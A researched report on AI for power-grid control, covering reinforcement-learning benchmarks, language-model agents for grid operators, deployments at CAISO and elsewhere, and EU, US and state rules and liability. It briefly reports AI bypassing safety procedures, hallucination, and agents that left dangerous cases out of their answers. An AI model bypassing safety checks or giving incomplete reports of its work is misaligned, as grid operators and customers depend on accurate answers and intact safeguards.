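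RL2Grid deliberately tested standard algorithms, and specialised ones have since done much better. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports that a controller modelled on AlphaZero survived 98.43 percent of an 8,064-step month on the 14-substation grid, and describes that benchmark as effectively solved. If the failed episodes ended halfway through on average, the controller would black out the grid in about one month out of 32, which would be a poor record for a power company. To show with 95 percent confidence that blackouts occur less than once in ten years, the controller would have to run for about 360 simulated months without one.

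To make the larger grids more manageable, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained one neural network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each possible action. A second network then chose from the few hundred actions predicted to be safest. On the 14-substation grid, the controller survived every week-long test episode. On 36 substations, it earned 94.6 percent of the reward of an exhaustive search that simulated every action one step ahead, and on 118 it lasted up to 284 percent longer than plain PPO.

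The exhaustive search, which involves no learning, also survived every episode on the smallest grid. On 36 substations it scored higher than the learned controller, but took an average of 184 milliseconds per step, compared with about one millisecond for the learned controller. That is fast enough when the grid needs a decision only every five minutes. The case for learning is stronger on networks with thousands of substations, where an operator must plan several moves ahead and check each plan against every possible failure, but these experiments did not test networks that large.

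### Several controllers on one grid

Real transmission networks are divided among companies and regional control centres. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each simulated grid into zones, each with its own learned controller. On the 118-substation grid, 11 controllers share the switching. All receive the same reward, and the experimenter decides whether each receives data on the whole network or only its own zone.

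This benchmark also includes, for comparison, a controller that never acts. On the 14-substation grid, over two years of test data, it kept the grid running for 18 percent of an episode. A multi-agent form of PPO managed 79 percent, and a single PPO controller that could see the whole grid managed 38 percent. QPLEX, another well-known method, managed 4 percent, so its switching was considerably worse than leaving the grid alone. Adding safety constraints reduced the scores to between 1 and 19 percent. The idle rule, which helped single controllers a lot, reduced the multi-agent scores to about 20 percent. The researchers think the rule left the multi-agent controllers too few chances to practise moves that several zones had to make together.

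The controllers did better at changing generation than at switching. On the 118-substation grid, where episodes lasted a week, doing nothing scored 29 percent, multi-agent PPO scored 58 percent and the single controller scored 67 percent. The same multi-agent method failed at switching on that grid. Marchesini and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of possible arrangements, which makes it very hard to find a useful sequence of moves by trial and error. An action that relieves a line in one zone can also overload a distant line in another. The penalty arrives late and applies to all the controllers, so it doesn't identify the one whose action caused it. Early mistakes are also hard to undo, because waiting times prevent a quick reversal and an overloaded line may disconnect in the meantime.

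Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would leave much untested. Grid2Op's demand and generation data are synthetic, and the benchmarks sample failures at random instead of checking the failure of each component, as the N-1 rule requires. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that the simulator itself handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand. It also omits very fast electrical changes and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protective relays. A controller could therefore run the simulated grid for years without encountering anything like the Iberian blackout or the Blue Cut losses.

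### When many operators use AI

The controllers in MARL2GRID-TR share one goal, but companies that generate and sell electricity have their own. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what might happen as more of these companies adopt AI. It adapts a 2020 game-theoretic model in which generators decide how much power to produce and load aggregators decide how much to buy for their customers. Generators want low costs, aggregators want high benefits, and both incur a heavy penalty for any mismatch between production and consumption. The model defines social welfare as the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty.

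One randomly chosen company moves at a time. It picks action a, worth u(a) to it, with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where the sum covers every action a′ that the company can consider, and T sets how strongly it prefers the best one. Poor choices remain possible. If there are two options and T·u is 5 lower for the worse one, the company will choose it about 0.7 percent of the time, or roughly seven times in 1,000 moves.

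The RAND team represented AI as four advantages: considering every action instead of only those close to the current one, moving more often, losing communications less often, and choosing the best action more reliably. They tested each advantage with one, three, six, ten and twelve adopters of each type, and with only generators or only aggregators adopting it. They ran every combination 50 times for 1,000 moves.

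Welfare collapsed only when AI users had the wider choice of actions. With few adopters, welfare climbed slowly towards its maximum near zero and stayed there. As adoption grew, welfare rose faster, but more of the runs later fell towards about −4.5 million on the model's scale and did not recover. The number of adopters at which runs began to collapse is uncertain because the text is inconsistent about whether the stable case had three or six of each type. When the team restricted AI users to small changes as well, welfare settled at about −970,000, worse than with a few unrestricted AI users but far better than in the collapsed runs.

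Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI could make a grid less efficient if its possible actions are unconstrained, a significant proportion of operators use it, and it has some chance of making inefficient decisions. A company without AI can make only a small mistake, which the next few companies can correct, but a company with AI can occasionally make one so large that the others may be unable to compensate before somebody makes another. The team recommends human oversight, limits on the range of AI decisions, or using AI where a mistake would do little harm.

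The mechanism is plausible, but the result is partly built into the model. The AI users have learned nothing. They are the original model's players, who could always consider every action, and the "human" players are a restricted version of them. The team's reconstruction of the original model already produced the bad outcome without AI, and it did not fully reproduce the 2020 paper's results. A real tool that considered more options would presumably also choose better among them, but the main experiment gave AI users only the additional options.

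A single stylised model like this also cannot show how likely a blackout is, because it contains no overloaded lines, failing substations or cascades. A fall in "welfare" means only that costs and mismatches have grown. A regulator also cannot use the model to work out what share of companies could safely use AI, because that depends on the market, the software and the physical network. The model does support testing AI tools in groups, because a tool that helps its first few users may behave differently when most of the market has it.

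### Learned controllers on real grids

The best-documented attempt to bring a learned controller into a real control room took place in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. It grew out of Grid Mind, a program that Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested on a simulated 14-bus network in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In November 2019 the team installed a successor at the control centre of Jiangsu's state-owned power company. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software received a snapshot of the network around the city of Zhangjiagang every five minutes, then calculated voltage settings for 12 generators at five power plants.

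Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The software produced valid settings for 99.41 percent of them. Voltage was outside its limits in 1,019 snapshots, and the software fully corrected 1,014 of these. The settings also reduced the power lost in transmission by an average of 3.6 percent. At one decision every five minutes, a 0.59 percent failure rate would mean between one and two invalid settings a day, so the system would need a check to catch them.

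These figures appear to have been calculated. The team fed real snapshots of the grid into the power-flow program that the operators used, which computed what would have happened under the new settings. The paper does not report that the software adjusted any generator without approval. The only such trial it mentions is a project under way, in which a learned controller would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone by itself.

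Diao and colleagues made two extra copies of each snapshot, shuffled the data, and used 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. If they shuffled all the copies together before splitting them, as the description suggests, the controller had already trained on about 96 percent of the snapshots it was tested on.

A later test avoided this problem but found a limited benefit from reinforcement learning. *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from early 2020, with 1,000 kept for testing. The reinforcement-learning controller, using its single best guess, failed on 22 of the test cases. A simpler network that copied successful actions failed on 21. Choosing settings at random failed on only 13, but took about 12 attempts per case, while the trained networks took one. An operator could not try 12 random settings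 on a live grid, so the trained networks still had a practical advantage. However, the comparison suggests most of these cases were not very difficult.

Neither study is independent evidence. The power company paid for the Jiangsu project, and its employees helped write the 2020 paper. Five of the six people behind the later test worked at the institute that had developed the controller. A brief search in December 2026 found no published results from the trial without approval and no outside evaluation, but it could have missed reports in Chinese.

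Other Chinese projects also used real data but did not show that a controller had acted on a live network. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), some of whom were from the power company in Zhejiang province, trained controllers to adjust line flows in planning studies. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid. Three of its controllers corrected every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases respectively.

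One possible exception is Siemens's Active Network Management package. Cassiadoro and colleagues, writing for a US national laboratory, list it among real uses of AI and describe it as operating grids autonomously. They do not say whether it learns from data or follows written rules, and they give no results. So these sources do not establish that any learned controller has run part of a real grid without a person approving each action, though undisclosed commercial systems may have done so.

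The same laboratory report found that most AI methods proposed for power systems had never reached practical use. Its reasons include a shortage of realistic data on rare emergencies, constant changes in the network's layout, and operators' distrust of software they cannot inspect. Marchesini and colleagues propose a gradual route to practical use that includes "shadow mode", in which a controller receives live data and records what it would have done while people continue to run the grid. This would show how the software handles real measurements, including bad ones, but engineers would still need simulations or trials on a small part of the network to learn how the grid responds to the controller's actions.

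## Language-model agents as assistants to grid operators

The controllers in those simulations learned to choose from a fixed list of grid actions. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from text, so an engineer can ask one in ordinary English what would happen if a certain line failed. But the models can produce wrong numbers that look right. Developers therefore leave the electrical calculations to conventional engineering software. They build agents, in which a language model can run this and other programs, read the output and decide what to do next. In *eGridGPT*, by its own account the first research effort to apply language models in a grid control room, the model suggested actions and a physics-based simulation tested them.

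### From a request to a checked proposal

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype that follows the usual steps. An engineer who has loaded a test network might type a request to raise the load at junction 10 to 50 MW. The language model identifies the network, junction and value, and picks a function that makes the change. The function runs a solver, a program that calculates the flow on every line and, in this case, finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. Ordinary code then checks that the solver reached a solution and that power in and power out balance. The model writes a reply from the stored results, under instructions never to make up a number. Argonne National Laboratory, where the team works, presents GridMind as a "reasoning partner for grid operators", which makes it a decision-support system.

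Jin and colleagues tested six language models on the problem of finding the cheapest settings for a 118-junction network, and all six solved it every time. This is limited evidence of the models' ability, because a solver did the calculation and the models had only three functions to choose from. When asked for the five lines whose failure would do the most damage, five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137 percent, while GPT-5 Mini replaced one line and reported 165 percent. The researchers had no reference answer to compare these with. They could have calculated one for the worst overload by removing each of the network's lines and transformers in turn, since there are fewer than 200 in total.

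A sample run in the paper shows how a number can come from a solver and still be wrong. The agent first said it had solved the case, then listed 4,242 MW of load and only 3,868 MW of generation, although generation has to cover the load plus losses. It pointed out the gap of about 374 MW, offered two possible explanations and advised the user to check, but nothing stopped the run. The same reply put the most heavily loaded line at about 4 percent of its limit, which is hard to reconcile with a 137 percent overload after a single failure on the same network, unless the two calculations used different limits.

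*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards control. The system starts with a network that has overloaded lines, voltages out of range or junctions cut off from supply. A language model drafts a plan to fix these problems, using switches first, then batteries, and cutting customers' demand only as a last resort. Another agent carries out the plan on a copy of the network, and a validator recalculates the power flows. The validator approves the plan if it has cleared the problems without causing new ones. If the plan has made no improvement, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and the model tries again.

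The Grid-Agent team tested six language models on networks of up to 69 junctions. Four solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63 and 44 percent. The weakest model rarely cut demand, which may explain why it failed in scenarios that could be solved no other way. The tests were easier than real grid operation in one respect, because the models could choose where to place batteries, whereas a control room has to use the ones already there. The team describes the system as an exploration rather than a finished product, and has not yet compared its plans with those of conventional optimisation software.

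The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares such systems by whether they have an explicit check that fails safely or only relay the solver's output. It rates GridMind's checking as "implicit" and Grid-Agent's as "partial".

### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

A grid that meets the N-1 rule can still fail if it loses two components at once. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous double failures on a 39-junction network. The 46 lines and transformers that could fail form 1,035 pairs. Each agent had two quick ranking tools to help it decide where to look, but could run an exact calculation for only 80 pairs before submitting the 20 it considered worst.

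A separate program, hidden from the agents, had calculated all 1,035 pairs. The main score was the share of the true 20 worst pairs that an agent both checked and submitted, averaged over eight versions of the grid with different loads and generation.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: check the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
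| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The simple rule was one of the two ranking tools, so GPT-5.5 could have beaten its own score by working down that list until its 80 checks ran out. Qwen3.5 worked down the other list, which is based on estimates of how power shifts after a failure and did no better than chance on this network. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst pairs but submitted an answer for only one of the eight grids. It also wrote line numbers in the wrong format about 51 times per run. Mistral-Nemo stopped after using about a third of its checks and asked for some of them twice.

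None of the language models used the tool for adjusting generators to relieve the overloads. A scripted program used it and reduced the severity of the 20 worst cases by about 8 percent. Mylonas and colleagues count a dangerous case as "false-safe" if the agent leaves it out of its checked answer. An operator who took GPT-5.5's list as complete would have missed an average of 14 of the 20 worst pairs. The test's simplified calculation leaves out voltage, so it cannot detect voltage problems like those that brought down the Iberian grid.

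Agents scored much higher in Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues' *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), which covers the seconds after a disturbance. In the model-repair task, they received a computer model of a solar plant whose controls reacted far too strongly. The model failed all eight quality tests, and after a dip in voltage its output paused for about 19 seconds, an exaggerated version of what some inverters did during the Blue Cut fire. The agents could change only four control settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten sessions, usually at the first attempt, by cutting the settings to roughly a tenth of their original values. The smaller Haiku 4.5 repaired it in nine.

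The fault-screening task began with ten short circuits lasting 20 to 200 milliseconds. Agents had to pick the three most dangerous using records of similar cases, simulate them, identify the one that would make the grid unstable and test a remedy. Picking the three longest would have missed the unstable case, which lasted 160 milliseconds. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they could not get the simulator to run, not because they misjudged the danger. Successful runs typically took six to twelve minutes.

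Much of the gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from how much the agents had to decide for themselves. The instructions for fault screening listed seven steps, while the search for double failures left each agent to plan how to use 80 checks. The high scores also come from only one solar plant and one set of short circuits, each repeated ten times. Even for those cases, ten successes out of ten are too few to rule out frequent failures.

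In *PowerBench* (2026), which uses artificial data, leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when the analysis covered several devices. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better access to data would not have prevented them.

### Why a check is only as good as its records

A physics check can stop many bad proposals before they reach the grid. It calculates the power flows an action would cause and blocks the action if any line would exceed its limit. The limits come from the utility's records, so if those are wrong, the check can give the wrong result even when its calculation is correct.

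Suppose a line can safely carry 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), but the records list its limit as 120. An agent proposes a switching plan that would load the line to 110 MVA. A check against the records shows 10 MVA to spare and passes the plan, so the line ends up carrying 10 percent more than it safely can. Repeating the check, or having a second agent run it, would give the same result. The check would still catch larger errors, such as a plan that loaded the line to 130 MVA, but it misses any overload between the true limit and the recorded one.

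*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated 14-junction network. With correct ratings, the check let through no unsafe actions, but this result was guaranteed because the study used the same model to check actions and to define which ones were unsafe.

| True ratings below recorded ratings by | Unsafe actions that passed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 30% |

At the 20 percent level, a line that can carry 100 MVA appears in the records as 125, a slightly larger error than in the example. The percentages are not a forecast for a real grid, because Rafy invented the line ratings and a random program, rather than a language model, proposed the actions. On another network, the share wrongly let through would depend on how many proposals would load a line above its true limit but within the recorded one.

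An operator could allow for bad records by treating every rating as 20 percent lower. The line in the example would then have a working limit of 96 MVA, and the check would block the plan for 110 MVA. But it would also block a harmless plan for 98 MVA, and the operator would give up a fifth of the capacity on every line with an accurate record.

Errors in records other than ratings can also let unsafe requests through. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local network in which groups of solar plants ask to export more power, with each request designed to bring the voltage close to its limit. When the records were accurate, a physics check passed 3 percent of the unsafe requests. It passed 42 percent when the records assigned a solar plant to the wrong phase (one of the three live conductors of the supply), and 24 percent when they understated a line's impedance. A stricter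 check, which also read customers' meters and tried out part of the change first, reduced those figures to 12 and 10 percent, but it also rejected 22 percent of safe requests when nothing was wrong.

Language models with access to the meters noticed many of these mistakes themselves. In 23 unsafe requests involving a wrong phase, a script that trusted the records caused 13 voltage violations, compared with four for Claude Haiku 5.5, one for Sonnet 5.5 and none for Opus 5.5. The sample is too small to rank the models. With accurate data, the models were cautious and allowed only 68 to 76 percent of the extra export that would have been safe.

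Studies of falsified data and manipulated agents, including Xia's, similarly suggest that a check adds little independent assurance if it relies on the same data as the agent.

### In service and on trial in 2026

Most of the tools that companies and US laboratories brought to grid and power-plant operators in 2026 only make recommendations. The clearest example already in use is AI Genie, a set of agents from the software company OATI. The California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, uses it to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Mistakes in these reviews can spread because other software needs accurate data on what is disconnected, as the Midwest ISO found in 2003.

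Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 700 such requests a day and that reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. Each night, AI Genie reviews more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages for new problems. OATI describes some of its agents as autonomous, but only in the sense that an event can trigger them without a user's request, and people still make the decisions.

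Khuhro, an OATI executive, reports the software's speed but not how many problems it missed. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators tested the four agents one at a time during the pilot because AI systems can "hallucinate", or make things up. The human reviewers cannot repeat every check and still save most of the 40 hours, so how much protection they add will depend on which results they check and whether they also look at requests the software has not flagged.

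Emerson's agents for power and water plants may act after a human approves, as well as make recommendations. The company, a US maker of industrial control systems, announced five of them in July for release in the autumn and plans another 28 (Emerson, 2026). They run inside its plant-control software, where they are meant to look for failing equipment, trace the causes of faults and sort alarms. If the start-up of a steam turbine stalls, an agent should identify the cause and suggest a remedy. The announcement describes the agents as "taking action with human approval" but does not list the actions.

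Emerson claims that its agents shorten diagnosis from hours or days to minutes. It supports this with two anecdotes from early users and gives no error rates. The agent that ranks alarms when hundreds arrive at once needs particularly careful testing, because an operator may never look at an alarm it ranks low.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, is testing tools from Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre. Certrec quotes an adviser to the laboratory who calls the centre a test bed "without real-world consequences". The tools combine generative AI with built-in knowledge of physics, partly to reduce hallucinations, and could help operators decide which lines to shut off during a wildfire. PNNL (2026) presents them as decision support and argues that operators need such help because data centres can change their demand within tens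 of milliseconds. Advice cannot arrive in time for changes that fast, so it can only help operators prepare for them.

The Department of Energy is also paying for earlier-stage work through its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. POWER magazine reports that the department announced 278 projects on 22 July, nearly all of them first-phase tests of whether an idea works. Siemens Energy leads "Autonomous Topology Control at Scale", which addresses the substation-switching problem that researchers have given to reinforcement-learning controllers. Despite the title, the software will rank switching options, and an operator will review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. EPRI won an award for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, but the magazine does not specify whether its agents would act or only advise.

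Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a Genesis project for analysis, not control. Its models learn from voltages, power flows and frequency instead of text. Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI scientist, claims that they can cut the time needed to study new data-centre connections from months or years to minutes.

Letting any of these tools act unsupervised would require evidence that developers do not yet have. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power systems and three other engineering fields and finds the same gaps in each, including no safety guarantees under distribution shift, no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness and inadequate human oversight. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an agent for assessing new grid connections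 and is unrelated to Argonne's GridMind, lists several practical obstacles for utilities: sensitive network models must stay on the utility's own computers, the agent has to work with existing control systems, someone has to monitor it in operation, and regulators have to accept decisions made with its help.

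## Laws and standards for AI that controls electricity supply

No mandatory US standard appears to specify how utilities must test a learned system before it runs part of the grid. The European Union has written such rules, but they will not apply until December 2027. US utilities work under general reliability standards, voluntary guidance and a few state measures.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. For infrastructure, the Act's preamble narrows this to systems that directly protect equipment or people and that the network could run without. A program that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably qualify, but one that forecasts tomorrow's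 demand probably would not, even though a bad forecast could leave the grid short of power.

Tools that recommend a switching plan to an operator are harder to classify. The Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk and only does narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting information before a person assesses it. The supplier makes that judgement itself and must document it.

Article 9 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risk for as long as the systems are in use. They must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test each system against thresholds they set in advance. The Act does not specify a maximum failure rate, so a supplier could choose a high one if that suited the system's purpose, and would then need few trials to show that the system met it.

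Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the system to withstand faults, errors and attacks, including attempts to corrupt its training data. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible methods. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. An operator has time to review and override a plan that software proposes for the next day, but not an action that a controller takes in a hundredth of a second. Under the Act, oversight should suit the system's autonomy and context, but engineers are left to work out what should replace human intervention when a system acts too fast for it.

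The utility using the system has lighter duties than the supplier. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, and keep its logs for at least six months.

National authorities enforce these duties and can demand a supplier's documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But suppliers of electricity systems assess their own compliance before sale, so no outsider has to examine the evidence before a utility starts using the product. Suppliers must report "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but most blackouts are reversible, so a 16-hour blackout might count only if it caused death, serious injury or serious damage to property or the environment.

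These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending regulation of 8 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows the European Commission to reduce the duties for such products where other EU safety laws protect people equally well. It cannot do so for the electricity systems on the high-risk list. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

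The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates it. Software that runs an army base's own power network would be exempt if nobody else used it, but would lose the exemption once a civilian utility adopted it. Targeting software for armed forces is also exempt. The Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force, so limits on targeting software have to come from international law, national rules, or suppliers' use restrictions such as Anthropic's.

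### NERC's mandatory standards

The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended making reliability rules mandatory, and Congress did so in 2005. NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them. The standards bind companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, and penalties can exceed $1.5 million a day for each violation. Local distribution networks mostly fall under state regulators instead.

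The standards mainly prescribe results and capabilities, whatever technology a company uses. A transmission operator has to keep its area within operating limits and reassess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Another standard, TOP-010, requires a monitor that warns operators when their alarm program fails, which is the fault that misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. The requirement would apply equally to an alarm program based on machine learning, but the monitor would detect a crash and not a mistake in how the program ranked alarms.

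NERC also requires companies to staff real-time reliability positions with people who have passed its certification exam, so an AI agent cannot fill one. The requirement does not stop a certified operator from letting a learned controller adjust equipment, just as operators already leave automatic generation control running. So far, operators have had little reason to test how much control they can hand over. ERCOT operates most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support that gives staff real-time recommendations.

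NERC's cybersecurity standards may restrict learned systems more in practice. *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (Mondaq, 2026), a law-firm briefing, explains that any system with access to the grid's critical computers must meet strict rules on access, changes and security testing. A supplier that updates its model every few weeks would struggle to comply. These rules control who can alter the software and how, so a utility could follow them all and still install a model that makes bad switching decisions.

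In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a surge of research and new products as the grid grows more complex. The white paper is not binding, and as of late 2026 NERC does not appear to have adopted a standard specifically for machine-learning systems.

The AI standards that NERC is developing treat data centres as electricity customers. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that FERC told NERC in July to submit rules for large computing loads by the end of the year. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that the draft covers loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, and that in mid-October it still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators.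 Such rules could reduce the danger of data centres disconnecting from the grid at the same time, as they did in Virginia, but they would not govern an AI system that a utility uses to switch lines.

### International guidance on operational technology

Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have published advice on AI in control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, to understand AI's particular risks, decide whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. The dangers it describes include models that become less accurate as a plant changes and AI that bypasses safety procedures. It also says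 that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings.

The guidance is voluntary and does not specify an acceptable failure rate or a sufficient number of tests. It could still have some indirect legal force, because a court deciding whether a utility took reasonable care can consider what experts recommended at the time.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana is unusual in having a statute on AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required a way to switch off the AI's control and return to human control. The enacted version, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), dropped that requirement and requires only a risk management policy.

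| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system controlling a facility, in whole or part | Only "critical" AI, with exemptions |
| Switching off the AI's control | Must be possible within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Running the facility without the AI | Fallback and redundancy plan | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Annual review, and testing | Written after deployment, with no review or test |

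The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The duty arises only after deployment, so a power company could run the system before writing down how it manages the risks. The Act names no enforcer and sets no penalty or deadline.

The Act also leaves unclear which grid systems it covers. Its definition of a critical facility, taken from a law on trespass, includes power plants, substations and switching stations. But the Act applies only if the AI is also a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used that phrase for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, so a Montana court might hesitate to apply it to opening a circuit breaker. Four of the Act's exemptions closely follow the EU's,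 including the one for preparatory work. Another covers software that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if its terms of use forbid unlawful content. Many of the language-model assistants that grid operators are starting to use in control rooms would probably qualify.

The rest of the Act restricts government. If a state or local rule limits the lawful use of computing in a way that infringes property or free-expression rights, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest, while the final Act lists having a risk policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still justify a shutdown rule, but its officials would have to argue for an interest that the legislature removed from the bill.

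### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit a written inventory of every AI use within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, according to an article in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order opens an inquiry and does not report any results, although the article's headline calls it an audit. Utilities will then report twice a year, and the commission will use the information to decide what rules it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

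The order defines AI to include systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as those that decide, so it covers the forecasting and advisory tools that the EU and Montana may leave out. The commission plans to compare utilities' procedures with accepted governance frameworks, but the order itself does not forbid any use or require tests. An inventory will also show the commission how many utilities rely on the same supplier's model, which can reveal a common-mode risk that individual utilities cannot see.

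Other states are also still gathering facts. Arizona's regulator has questioned utilities about AI in forecasting, buying power and planning. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned for a review of each AI system and the degree of human oversight, as WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports. Attorney General William Tong said utilities were certainly using AI but had not disclosed how much.

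### Who pays for an outage

Suppose a learned controller opens the wrong line and 200,000 homes lose power for ten hours. NERC could penalise the utility for any standard it broke, even unintentionally. The Mondaq briefing treats as unsettled whether an AI's decision exposes the utility to the same penalties as a human's. It probably does, because the duties fall on the company whichever tool it uses. The penalties would not compensate customers for spoiled food or lost business.

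Customers of many US utilities must prove gross negligence, a failure to take even slight care, to win damages for an outage. The utilities' tariffs, the terms of service that state regulators approve, exclude liability for ordinary negligence. A grocery chain proved gross negligence and won damages from Consolidated Edison after New York City's 25-hour blackout in 1977. But the state's highest court rejected a claim by Julius Strauss, a tenant who fell on dark basement stairs during the blackout, because his landlord was the company's customer for the stairs' electricity. The judges feared that a wider duty would expose the company to claims from millions of people. In Texas, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits.

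The usual justification for these limits is that a utility has to serve everyone at regulated prices, and liability for one blackout could bankrupt it or sharply raise bills. The limits also weaken a utility's incentive to test new software carefully, since customers bear most of the loss. State regulators can restore some of that incentive by refusing to let a utility pass the costs of imprudent decisions on to customers.

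No court appears to have decided whether it is grossly negligent to give an AI system control of a grid without validating it. Claimants would first need to know what the system did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did or why. Missing records make a claim harder to prove, although a court might treat the failure to keep them as further evidence of carelessness.

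The utility, or an injured customer, could also sue the supplier for a defective product. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and many states do not allow product or negligence claims for purely financial losses. A utility would then depend on its contract, which may cap what the supplier owes. Ordinary liability insurance may also exclude losses from AI. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory note in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025) that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to have a supplier adapt its product, which suggests they would struggle to negotiate better liability terms too.

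A revised EU directive will give claimants a clearer route to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link. The directive covers injury and damage to private property but not a factory's lost production, which is often a large part of the cost of a blackout.

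In the example, the utility remains responsible to its regulators and would usually have to answer for the outage. The accountability gap is therefore narrower than it first appears, but most of the 200,000 households would still receive no compensation.

### Whether existing duties are enough

That continuing responsibility is the main argument against special rules for AI. The N-1 rule applies to every switching plan, whether an engineer, a conventional program or a neural network produced it, and a utility cannot excuse an overloaded line by blaming its software. Rules about a particular technology also have to define it, and the EU's treatment of forecasts shows that a definition can miss something important. Strict limits could also reduce reliability. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* argues that AI can help operators keep the system stable and restore service faster after an outage, and a slow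 approval process would delay those benefits.

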